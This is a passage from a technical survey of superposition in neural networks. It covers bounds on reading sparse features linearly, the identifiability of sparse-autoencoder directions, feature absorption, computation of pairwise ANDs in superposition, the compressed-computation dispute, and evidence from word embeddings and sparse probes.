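The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder is a linear map with a bias and a ReLU, which puts it between a purely linear readout and sparse optimisation. Garg and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, the lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) still holds with the bias and the ReLU, because neither reorders the readings. If an input without the feature has a higher reading than an input with it, no threshold can separate the two groups.

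This result is compatible with the toy models, where the ReLU made superposition worthwhile, because the two use different measures of success. In the running example, with random directions and 20 active features of value 1, the reading of an absent feature has a standard deviation of √(20/4096), or about 0.07, so a threshold of 0.5 separates active features from absent ones almost every time. But each feature is active on only one input in 50,000, so its variance is about 0.00002, while the variance of the interference is about 0.005, or 244 times larger. A linear readout has to shrink its readings nearly to zero to avoid adding more error than it removes. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that every linear readout leaves at least a fraction (n − m)/n of the total variance unexplained, which is 99.6 per cent here. A ReLU with a negative bias can set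 the readings of almost all absent features to zero.

The ReLU therefore barely increases the number of features a layer can separate in the worst case, but it greatly reduces the average squared error that training minimises. Whether a feature counts as being in linear superposition also depends on the criterion. Prieto and colleagues require that a linear readout explain nearly all of the feature's variance. The features in this example fail that test, even though a linear readout gives values within 0.5 of the truth on typical inputs.

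### Typical inputs instead of all inputs

The worst case in the proof by Garg and colleagues is an input on which k features happen to interfere in the same direction. On most inputs, some interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. Vompa (2026) works out how much this helps in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. He assumes that the feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and that neither the choice of active features nor their values, which are at most 1 in size, depends on the directions. Without noise, a width of

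m = (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

then keeps all n readings within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. The width grows in proportion to k and not k², because the sum of k terms with random signs is typically of size √k.

The table compares the guarantees for a million features. The linear readouts have a tolerance of 0.5, and "typical" means a probability of 99 per cent under Vompa's assumptions.

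| Readout | Inputs covered | Sufficient width, k = 20 | Sufficient width, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | All | 88,000 | 553,000 |
| One linear map | Typical | 3,100 | 7,600 |
| Sparse optimisation | All | 216 × a constant | 495 × a constant |

A layer of 4,096 dimensions meets the second condition for 20 active features but not for 50. The required widths are conservative, and a normal approximation is more realistic. Vompa tested the approximation in simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting, and it closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare. For the 4,096-dimension layer, the approximation predicts that with 50 active features, about six of the million readings would be wrong by more than 0.5 on a typical input. With 20 active features, such errors would practically never occur.

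The high-probability result looks more relevant to language models than the worst case, but it depends on the directions being random. A trained network has one fixed set of directions, and features in text occur in recurring combinations. If the features in a common combination interfere badly, the network will make the same error every time that combination appears. Training creates pressure to avoid such errors, as the toy models with correlated features showed, and related features can even support one another. Vompa points out that this support depends on familiar combinations, so the network would have to process a phrase like "Christmas in July" without it.

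Vompa places standard sparse autoencoders in the linear regime, whether they use a ReLU or a fixed number of active latents. The proof covers only functions that act on each latent separately, so it does not strictly apply to the second design, which compares latents with one another. He also argues that a language model could hold features too densely packed for these autoencoders to recover, because transformers can perform iterative sparse recovery, though this has not been observed in language models. If language models do work this way, the weak encoder that Bricken and colleagues chose as a precaution would miss features that the network can read. Autoencoders that refine their estimates over several steps, including one that Vompa proposes, are meant to recover such features.

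### Finding directions that nobody knows

Every guarantee so far assumes that an observer knows or can choose the feature directions. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where the observer has only the activations and must estimate both the directions and the feature values. The directions are identifiable if the data and the fitting method determine them, apart from their order, sign and scale.

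Sparse activations carry information about the feature directions. If only one feature is active at a time, each activation lies on a ray from the origin along that feature's direction. If two are active at a time, each activation lies on a plane spanned by their directions. Two planes that share a feature normally meet along its direction, so with enough noiseless data an observer could in principle find the planes and then the directions. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and far more combinations of 20, so no realistic dataset would contain enough examples of each. A sparse autoencoder also minimises a loss rather than looking for these intersections, so it can be relied on to find the true directions only if they minimise that loss and nothing else does.

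Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove a positive result in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that activations are exact sums of feature directions and that the feature values are independent, identically distributed and never negative. Their autoencoder uses the same matrix to encode and decode, and has no biases and no sparsity penalty. The theorem requires three further conditions:

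- the probability p that a feature is active approaches zero, so that practically every non-zero activation contains a single feature;
- no two feature directions have a positive dot product;
- the autoencoder has exactly as many latents as there are features.

Under these conditions, only the true directions, in any order, minimise the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder has more latents than features, the true directions still minimise the error, but the theorem no longer rules out other solutions.

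The second condition is restrictive because at most 2m non-zero vectors in m dimensions can all have dot products of zero or less with one another. Taking each axis in both directions reaches this maximum. The theorem therefore covers at most 8,192 features in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. The condition also excludes the pentagon from the toy models, because its neighbouring directions have positive dot products. The third condition is hard to satisfy deliberately because nobody knows n.

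Cui and colleagues also show that an autoencoder with exactly the right directions can return the wrong values when several features are active. If two features with opposite directions have the values 1 and 0.8, they largely cancel, as in the toy models, and the autoencoder returns 0.2 and 0. A third feature with a perpendicular direction and a value of 0.5 then appears to be the strongest. The reconstruction is still perfect, because the activation contains only 0.2 times the first direction from the pair.

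In this example the autoencoder has the right directions but returns the wrong values. The error is not entirely due to the autoencoder, since basis pursuit would return the same values. Some errors in the values leave the reconstruction unchanged. These errors span at least n − m dimensions, or 995,904 in the running example, and only sparsity can rule them out.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

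The directions themselves can also be wrong. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) study autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder matrices. They too assume exact sums of feature directions, non-negative values and no biases. They approximate the loss by considering one active feature at a time, which they justify for p of at most 1/n, or no more than one active feature per input on average. This approximate loss is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs each feature direction correctly on its own. Many solutions can do this, including some that contain no true feature direction. Tang and colleagues found such a solution in an experiment with four known features.

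A case with two features shows how this can happen. Let the feature directions be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the encoder compute the latents

z₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂) and z₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂).

When the feature values are non-negative, the ReLU changes nothing, so a decoder with directions (2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2)/3 inverts the encoder. It reconstructs every combination of the two features exactly, yet both latents respond to both features and neither decoder direction is a feature direction.

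A sparsity constraint excludes this solution. With decoder directions rescaled to length 1, a single feature of value 1 has an L1 penalty of about 2.24, compared with 1 for the true directions. Allowing only one active latent would also exclude it, because each feature would then need its own decoder direction. The negative result is therefore mainly a warning against judging an autoencoder by its reconstruction, and it does not show that sparse fitting fails in general. But the researcher has to choose the level of sparsity without knowing k, and a setting that allows more active latents than features can permit such solutions.

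A sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong directions. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and each takes the value 0 or 1, with "dog" active only when "animal" is. On a text about a dog, the true decomposition uses both directions and has an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary that replaces the "dog" direction with the normalised sum of the two can represent the same activation with one latent and a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. On texts about other animals, both dictionaries have a penalty of 1. The second dictionary therefore reconstructs every activation exactly with a lower total penalty, and a one-layer ReLU encoder can compute its latents. But its "animal" latent does not activate on texts about dogs. This pattern is called feature absorption, and Tang and colleagues prove that features nested in this way can produce local minima that show it. The example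 has two features in two dimensions, so a sparse autoencoder can make this error even without superposition.

Training can also stop before it reaches the best solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, where only the latent with the larger activation may be active at a time. One latent responds equally to both features and decodes to (½, ½), while the other never activates. The reconstruction is poor, but changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve it, as long as the same latents respond to the same features. Gradient descent can get stuck there even though a perfect solution exists. This gives some theoretical support to the common practice of restarting latents that have stopped activating.

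The remedies theorists propose tend to use information from outside the activations. Tang and colleagues suggest feature anchoring, which fixes some of the learned directions to directions already known, and they report better recovery. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Liu showing that an observer who can choose inputs and measure the responses can identify even an overcomplete set of directions. A sparse autoencoder usually works from a fixed sample of activations, without known directions or control over the inputs.

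The mathematics thus supports the second assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features outnumber dimensions, much more strongly than it supports the fourth, that a sparse fit finds their directions. A layer of a few thousand dimensions can hold millions of features, and a simple readout can recover them on typical inputs if at most a few dozen are active at once. The uniqueness theorem for autoencoders applies only when features practically never occur together and number at most twice the dimensions. If a language model held many more features than that, there would be more reason to use an overcomplete dictionary, but the theorem would not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder had found the right one.

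## Whether small networks compute with more features than neurons

Storing a feature means keeping its value readable while other features share the same dimensions. A language model must also compute features that its input does not contain, such as "this bank is a riverbank" from "the word is bank" and "the text is about rivers". Combining features this way takes a nonlinear function, and each neuron supplies only one. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions.

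The reconstruction experiment by Elhage and colleagues could not show that a network can compute with more features than it has neurons, because its readout gave every feature its own ReLU. The network therefore never ran short of nonlinear functions. The question matters for sparse autoencoders because researchers often fit them to the outputs of a layer of neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did with their layer of 512. If 512 neurons could compute only 512 functions, there would be less reason to look for thousands of new features in their outputs.

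### A network that computes absolute values

The 2022 paper included one experiment with some real computation, which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey. The network receives sparse inputs that can be negative and has to output the absolute value of each one, using a hidden layer with fewer neurons than there are features. Separate circuits for the features would need two neurons each, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On sparse inputs, the trained network instead shared neurons between features, and several neurons together produced each output.

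Elhage and colleagues traced one way the network kept this sharing from causing errors. When a positive value of the first feature wrongly raises the output for the second, another neuron active on the same inputs can push the second output below zero. The ReLU on that output then sets the negative value to zero, as in the storage experiments. The example shows that training can find shared circuits, but it covers one small network and does not show how many functions a layer could compute.

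### All pairwise ANDs from random connections

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network by hand to approach that question in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. The input is a list of n features, each 0 or 1, with at most k active. The task is to compute the logical AND of every pair, giving n(n − 1)/2 outputs. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 inputs, using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons.

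The construction shares neurons as follows:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. Its output is then the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if none is active.
2. To read the AND of two particular inputs, find all the neurons connected to both and average their outputs.
3. If both inputs are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, or neither, a neuron fires only when other active inputs happen to be in its subset. This is rare when few inputs are active.

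In an example layer with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, where each neuron is connected to each input with probability 0.1, about 100 neurons are connected to any given pair of inputs. The reading for a pair is the average output of these neurons. If only inputs A, B and C are active, a neuron connected to A and B outputs 1, or 2 if it is also connected to C, so the expected reading for "A and B" is 1.1. For A and an inactive input D, a neuron fires only if it is also connected to B or C, and the expected reading is 0.2. For two inactive inputs it is about 0.03. Averaging over about 100 neurons keeps the readings close to these values, so a threshold of 0.6 almost always correctly determines whether both inputs are active. The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron.

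Guaranteeing small errors for every input with at most k active features requires a more careful construction. Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²n/√m for a layer of m neurons. A pair of inputs then shares about log⁴n neurons, whatever the width, while the number also connected to a given third input shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The error therefore falls as the layer grows, and for fixed k a width of order log⁸n/ε² keeps all errors below ε. This is far less than n² for very large n, but the formula is of little use for layers of realistic size. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸n, with base-2 logarithms, is already about 25 billion for a million features.

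The same construction can work when the layer's input features are themselves in superposition. A linear map first reads each feature along its own direction, with some interference. The construction is also linear before the ReLU, so a single set of input weights can do both steps. The theorem for this case gives a width of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the paper's abstract gives the larger n^(2/3).

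Chaining such layers is harder because errors accumulate. Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each computing layer to push slightly wrong values back towards 0 or 1. They conclude that a network of width m can imitate logical circuits of width about m^1.5, using twice as many layers as the circuit. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

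### Computing takes more room than storing

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features requires a much wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe the result and its conditions.

The proof counts the information in the weights. Suppose a network has to compute T different ANDs and output them in a specified order. Each of the T! possible orders is a different function, so each needs different weights. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(T!) bits, which is of order T log T. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits. A network with two m-by-m weight matrices and 8 bits per weight can hold that much only if m is at least 1,075. In general, if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, the width must be at least of order √(T log T). The bound has the same form even if the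 network is allowed to fail on a fixed share, below one half, of a suitable set of test inputs.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. With at most two active inputs, about √T log T neurons are enough to compute any list of T ANDs. Thresholding the outputs at ½ gives exact answers, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating error.

A network of width m can therefore compute at most on the order of m²/log m functions. For 4,096 neurons, this is about 1.4 million with base-2 logarithms, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. That is many times the number of neurons, but far below the exponential number of directions that fit into the same space.

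The all-pairs construction is consistent with this bound because the two results concern different tasks. A million inputs have about 500 billion pairs, and the square root of that is about 700,000. Hänni and colleagues need a width of only order √n, or 1,000, apart from logarithmic factors and the tolerance. "All pairs" is one fixed function, so the weights need not encode which ANDs to compute or in what order. Selecting particular ANDs afterwards takes a readout for each one, and the width of the layer does not include the weights of those readouts.

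### ANDs that appear without training

Hänni and colleagues also proved that all pairwise ANDs can be read from an untrained layer with no biases and with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution.

The AND of inputs A and B can be read from two groups of neurons, those whose weights for A and B have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. The reading is the average output of the first group minus that of the second. In the simplest case, no other input is active and the weights have standard deviation 1. If only A is active, both groups have an average output of 0.40, so the reading is zero. If A and B are both active, their contributions add up in the first group and partly cancel in the second. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, which gives a reading of 0.47 that can be rescaled to 1. Other active inputs add noise and make the difference smaller, but it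 can still be detected with enough neurons, because averaging over m neurons shrinks the error roughly as 1/√m.

Researchers often test what a network represents by training linear readouts, called probes, on its activations. The theorem shows that a probe can succeed for a combination of features that the network never uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can find the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features in language models, as Marks observed in 2024. They caution that some of the features found by a sparse autoencoder may likewise be readable without playing any part in later computation.

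### The dense circuit that training finds

Training does not produce the sparse construction on this task. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute all pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, exactly three of which were active at a time. The standard network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. A linear readout, trained together with the neurons, produced the outputs. Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs counted equally, because otherwise the many inactive pairs would have dominated it.

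In the trained networks, every neuron had a substantial weight for every input. Each neuron's weights took only two values, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, and there was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value. For any two inputs A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, according to their weights for A and B. The table shows each group's output for a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

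| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 for A, −0.25 for B | −0.25 for A, 0.1 for B | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND of A and B. Other combinations of the same four columns give their other logical functions, including exclusive-or. The third active input adds noise to each neuron, and the readout averages it out.

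Every neuron contributes to every output in this circuit. Newgas estimates that the variance of its error is of order k²/m, which is lower than for the sparse construction as long as k grows more slowly than about √m/log²n. The estimate relies on approximations that Newgas does not prove. Hänni and colleagues chose sparse connections because these limit the interference at each neuron, which makes a proof possible. The dense circuit's neurons are noisier, but it averages over many more of them. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many small weights. The circuit needs sparse inputs. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as outputs roughly proportional to the sum of the two inputs.

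It is unclear how much of this the network learned. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights showed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas himself suggests as an alternative that storing sparse features along sufficiently random directions makes any logical combination of them readable, with some error. If so, most of the computation happens in the readout, and the circuit is close to the random layer of the theorem.

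### Fifty neurons for a hundred functions

The longest dispute about trained networks concerns a simpler task, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced as a test case for parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a network's weights into components. The network receives 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and has to compute the ReLU of each with 50 neurons. According to Newgas, Braun et al. called computing with too few neurons "compressed computation" and asked whether this and computation in superposition were "subtly distinct phenomena". Newgas distinguishes the two by reserving "computation in superposition" for computation on features that already overlap in the input. Later papers in the dispute use the term more broadly, for any layer that computes more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons between functions.

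The naive solution computes 50 of the functions with one neuron each and ignores the other 50. An active ignored input is negative half the time, and the correct answer is then zero. Otherwise it is uniform between 0 and 1, with a mean square of 1/3. Its expected squared error when active is therefore 1/6. The 50 computed functions have no error, so the average over all 100 is 0.0833 per feature. The network of Braun and colleagues had a lower loss than this and responded to all 100 inputs, so it appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

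Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for the advantage. In the original network, a fixed matrix E mapped each of the 100 inputs to a random unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. The neurons read from this space and wrote their results back into it, while a residual connection carried the embedded inputs past them unchanged. The network then read each output along the direction of the corresponding input. The target was ReLU(x) + x, so that the residual connection would supply x and the neurons would supply ReLU(x).

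But the residual connection does not supply exactly x. It supplies EᵀEx, and random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. To reach the target, the neurons have to produce

ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The off-diagonal entries of M are the negatives of the overlaps between directions, typically about 0.03 in size for 1,000 dimensions. The neurons therefore had an unintended second task, fitting a linear mixture of the inputs.

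Several experiments connect the low loss to this mixture. A plain network without embedding or residual connection, trained on ReLU(x) + Mx, reproduced the original results. Replacing M with a random symmetric matrix gave almost the same results. With M = 0, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. As Bhagat and colleagues increased the size of M's entries from zero, the loss fell until about 0.03 and then rose. The neurons' input and output weights lay mostly within the 50 dimensions in which M had its largest positive effect.

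Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixture had merely helped training find a shared solution that would also work without it. They took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it with M = 0. The loss went straight back to the naive level.

The mechanism is not fully explained. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone. These also beat the baseline and showed a similar dependence on the size of M, but their loss was higher than the trained network's. The figure of 0.0833 strictly applies only without the mixture, because the naive solution would need adjusting to targets that contain Mx. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The result at M = 0 does not depend on these details, and it removes the evidence that the original network computed 100 functions.

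### Changing the loss

Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote both earlier papers, returned to the task with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026). They removed the residual connection, which made the target exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons to minimise the average fourth power of the errors instead of the average square. Each of the 100 inputs was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average.

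Raising errors to a higher power penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones. For example, suppose 50 of 100 functions have an error of 1 and the rest have none. Spreading the error evenly, at about 0.71 per function, leaves the sum of squares at 50 but halves the sum of fourth powers, from 50 to 25.

The network handled half the functions and ignored the rest when trained with squared error. When trained with the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the same effect with every exponent above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was 28 times that of the trained network, and still 26 times after a constant offset was added to the ignored outputs.

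In the trained network, each input has a large positive weight, about 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and a small negative weight, about −0.02, to all the others. The neurons with large weights are the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, and any two codewords share few neurons. The output weights are close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, which is the linear map that comes nearest to undoing them. Each output is therefore read from roughly the same neurons that encode its input.

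Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by taking the activations that one input produced on its codeword's neurons and placing them on the neurons of another input's codeword of the same length. In every such pair, the second input's output became the largest. So which output is largest depends on which neurons are active, not on their exact strengths.

They also replaced the trained weights with a much shorter description, consisting of the list of codewords and three numbers: one value for all large input weights, one for all small ones, and a scale for the output weights. This network had 1.13 times the loss of the original. When they replaced the codewords too, a hand-designed code with five neurons per input, equal use of all neurons and small overlaps gave 1.12 times the original loss, while random codes not chosen to reduce overlaps gave 1.90 times. Two things remain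 unexplained: why the large weights vary as they do, and how the trained output weights differ from a pseudoinverse.

The resulting functions are imperfect. When only one input is active, its output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Because inputs share neurons, an active input also changes the outputs of inactive ones, and shrinking all the outputs reduces this interference.

Adding the random embedding back, without the residual connection, did not substantially change the results. Embedding the 100 inputs in 50 dimensions, so that the inputs themselves were in superposition, made the errors less even, but they were still far from the naive pattern. In a network ten times larger, with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread over all functions. In these last two cases, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked only the distribution of errors, not the code.

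They also describe independent work by Gibson (2026), *Neural networks learn bloom filters*. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item in a set by marking several positions, which other items can share. Gibson's network has a different task, reporting which inputs are active regardless of their size, but it too learns a binary code in which inputs share neurons. The trained network outperformed hand-designed alternatives, and nearly the same details remain unexplained in both cases.

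### A second look at the disputed networks

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, retrained both kinds of network on the clean task, with five runs each, and examined how well linear maps can read their codes. Their main measure is the average squared interference between features under a code's best linear readout, divided by the smallest value that any code with the same number of features and neurons could achieve. That minimum is the square of the Welch bound, or 0.0101 for 100 features and 50 neurons.

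| Measure, with each input active with probability 0.01 | Squared error | Fourth power | Random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference relative to the minimum | 19.0 | 1.0006 | 1.017 |
| Inputs to the ReLU that are negative and become zero | 4.6% | 48.6% | – |
| Test states on which network and linear readout agree | 99.1% | 21.8% | – |

The two trained networks differ clearly in the first row, but the random code is also close to the minimum, so low interference is not evidence that a network has learned to compute anything. In a larger set of runs, Borobia and colleagues found a more modest benefit of training. They calculated how many inputs can be active before some feature becomes impossible to detect with a linear rule and a threshold. With 50 neurons, the limit was four active inputs for codes trained with the fourth power and three for random codes. With 200 neurons and 400 features,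 the limits were eight and six.

The choice of test inputs may explain why the network trained with squared error looks almost linear in the other two rows. Borobia and colleagues tested the networks on inputs of 0 and 1, whereas training had used values between −1 and 1. A neuron that computes the ReLU of a single input looks linear on any test without negative values. The naive solution should therefore look linear here, even though its neurons do use the ReLU on the training inputs.

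The network trained with the fourth power was at least 95 per cent reliable at identifying the active inputs exactly when there were up to three of them, while the best linear readout of its code was that reliable up to four. Borobia and colleagues had expected the network to succeed over a wider range than any linear readout. With five or six active inputs the network did better than the readout, but neither was reliable.

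The network retrained with squared error had an average squared error of 0.00083 per output. Dividing by the 0.01 probability that a feature is active gives 0.083 per feature, which matches the naive baseline. The same calculation gives 0.119 for the network trained with the fourth power of the error. The fourth-power network shares its neurons among features, but by squared error, the measure used at the start of the dispute, it does worse than a network that ignores half its task. Its errors on active features are small, but many small errors on the outputs of inactive features raise the total.

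Whether a network computes in superposition thus depends on the loss as well as on sparsity. For storage, by contrast, squared error was enough to produce superposition in the toy models. Language models are trained with neither of these losses. They are usually trained with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct next word, and the toy results do not show which kind of solution cross-entropy favours.

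### Which assumptions survive

The network trained with the fourth power is the most favourable case for a sparse autoencoder. Its layer represents 100 features with 50 neurons, few features are active at once, and the swap test shows that the outputs follow the codewords. But its activations are only approximately sums of feature directions. Suppose two inputs with values 0.8 and −0.5 share a neuron, each with weight 0.34. The neuron outputs 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.10. Alone, the first input would produce 0.27 and the second 0, so the separate outputs do not add up to the joint one. This does not settle whether an autoencoder would recover the codewords. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test interpretability methods against a known solution.

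The assumption that features outnumber dimensions is false in the naive solution, because the layer represents 50 features with 50 neurons. A list of the neurons describes the layer completely.

In the original compressed-computation network, the embedding has 1,000 dimensions for 100 inputs, so there is no superposition in that space, whatever the neurons do. The 50 neurons respond to all 100 inputs, and an autoencoder fitted to them may well find a direction for each. But the layer's advantage comes from fitting a linear mixture, so it would be wrong to infer from the labels on those directions that the layer computes 100 separate ReLU functions. Changing one input at a time and comparing the outputs with ReLU(x) + Mx could expose this error, which a good reconstruction of the activations could not.

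A sparse autoencoder needs few features to be active at once, but each feature can involve many neurons, so dense circuits are less of a threat to it than they seem. When three on-or-off inputs are active, any layer's activation is exactly a constant plus seven vectors: one for each active input, one for each of the three pairs and one for the triple. The activations of the dense AND circuit are therefore sparse sums of fixed directions. As Newgas points out, the circuit is more of a problem for methods that try to explain a network by finding a small subset of its connections.

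The same sum also exists for a layer of random neurons. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, each with its own direction, and a wide enough random layer makes all the pairs readable. If every readable feature counts, such a layer represents far more features than it has neurons. The claim that features outnumber dimensions is therefore informative only for features that the rest of the network uses. The swap test provided evidence of such use in a network of 50 neurons, but a successful probe for an AND does not provide it in a network of any size.

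None of these results refutes the case that networks store features in superposition. The toy models of 2022 stored more features than they had dimensions without having to compute new ones, and a language model's residual stream collects features from its word embeddings and from every earlier layer. A layer that computed no more functions than it had neurons could still read from and write to a stream that holds features in superposition. However, by Adler and Shavit's bound, the number of stored features that any one layer can have computed on demand is at most roughly the square of its width.

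## Evidence from language models that does not depend on sparse autoencoders

Toy networks and theorems show that superposition is possible and sometimes worthwhile, but not that language models use it. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the evidence for superposition in language models as only indirect, with the success of sparse autoencoders as the main part. Using that success as evidence for superposition, and then using superposition to justify sparse autoencoders, is circular, so evidence from other methods matters. Much of that other evidence shows only that neurons are polysemantic or that directions overlap, not that a layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

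### Word vectors as sums of senses

The oldest evidence concerns word embeddings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, examined the idea that an ambiguous word's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have as separate words. For "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, the sum would be

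v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie, clothing) + α₂v(tie, match) + …

Each sense's weight is the proportion of the word's occurrences that have that sense. In the model of text that Arora and colleagues use, a single linear map turns a word's average context into its vector. If 70 per cent of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, its average context is a 70:30 mixture of the average contexts of its two senses. A linear map preserves this mixture, so the word's vector is a 70:30 mixture of the vectors for the two senses.

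To test this, they created words with two known senses. They replaced both words in each randomly chosen pair with one invented word throughout Wikipedia, then trained a vector for the invented word. With 10 pairs, the cosine similarity between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 per cent of the vocabulary, it was about 0.76. In a second test, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The vectors of real ambiguous words had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the nearest combination of their sense vectors. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.1 with the nearest combination of three sense vectors.

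These tests are good evidence that word vectors are sums, which is the first of the five assumptions behind sparse autoencoders. They don't support the second, because a sum of two perpendicular sense vectors would also pass both tests. Arora and colleagues use "superposition" to mean the sum itself. These embeddings also give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, so a readout can't recover the intended sense from that vector.

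Arora and colleagues also used sparse coding to decompose the 300-dimensional vectors into about 2,000 directions, with at most five per word. The directions for "tie" corresponded to clothing, sports seasons, scorelines, wiring and, apparently by mistake, opera singers. They supported the figure of 2,000 by repeating the procedure from different starting points, which recovered a large fraction of the directions. The directions also helped an algorithm pick out the true senses of ambiguous words from lists of 20 candidates, about as well as non-native speakers of English did. But the count of directions comes from fitting a sparse dictionary, so it has much the same weakness as a count of autoencoder latents.

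### Neurons that detect compound words

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for features in language models using sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to at most k neurons. They trained probes for more than 100 properties on seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Gurnee and colleagues' main evidence for superposition comes from compound words. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so "social security" is two tokens that together mean something different from either alone. For each of 21 such compounds, they collected 2,000 passages that ended in the compound and 8,000 that ended in a phrase containing only one of its two words. Many single neurons in early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly.

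On ordinary text, these neurons fired on more than the one compound each had seemed to detect. A neuron that detected "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven" and many other unrelated fragments. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a piece of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Groups of such neurons could still identify a compound. Three neurons in one layer each fired on "social security" and on other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

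Compound words suit this kind of sharing because only one two-token phrase can end at a given position, so two of them are never active together. When only one feature is active at a time, two dimensions can hold any number of features. If 100 features have directions spaced evenly around a circle and one of them is active with value 1, its own reading is 1 and the readings of its nearest neighbours are 0.998. A neuron can separate the active feature from its neighbours if its bias cancels everything up to 0.998 and its input weights are about 500 times larger, which scales the remaining 0.002 back up to 1.

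Gurnee and colleagues used a similar construction to predict that superposition would appear in a model's weights as large input weights together with large negative biases. In all seven models, this pattern was much stronger in the early layers. The pattern suggests superposition, but a neuron dedicated to one compound would also need a negative bias to stay off when only one of the two words is present.

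Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seemed to represent a single property, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but only 0.2 per cent in the largest. If these models use superposition, they use it more for some properties than for others, as the toy models did.

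The study shows clearly that neurons in early layers are polysemantic. It also makes it unlikely that they are polysemantic only because the features, though perpendicular to one another, are rotated away from the neurons. The 50 best single neurons in a layer detected compounds better than the 50 best of a set of random combinations of neurons, and single neurons should not have this advantage if the features were rotated arbitrarily.

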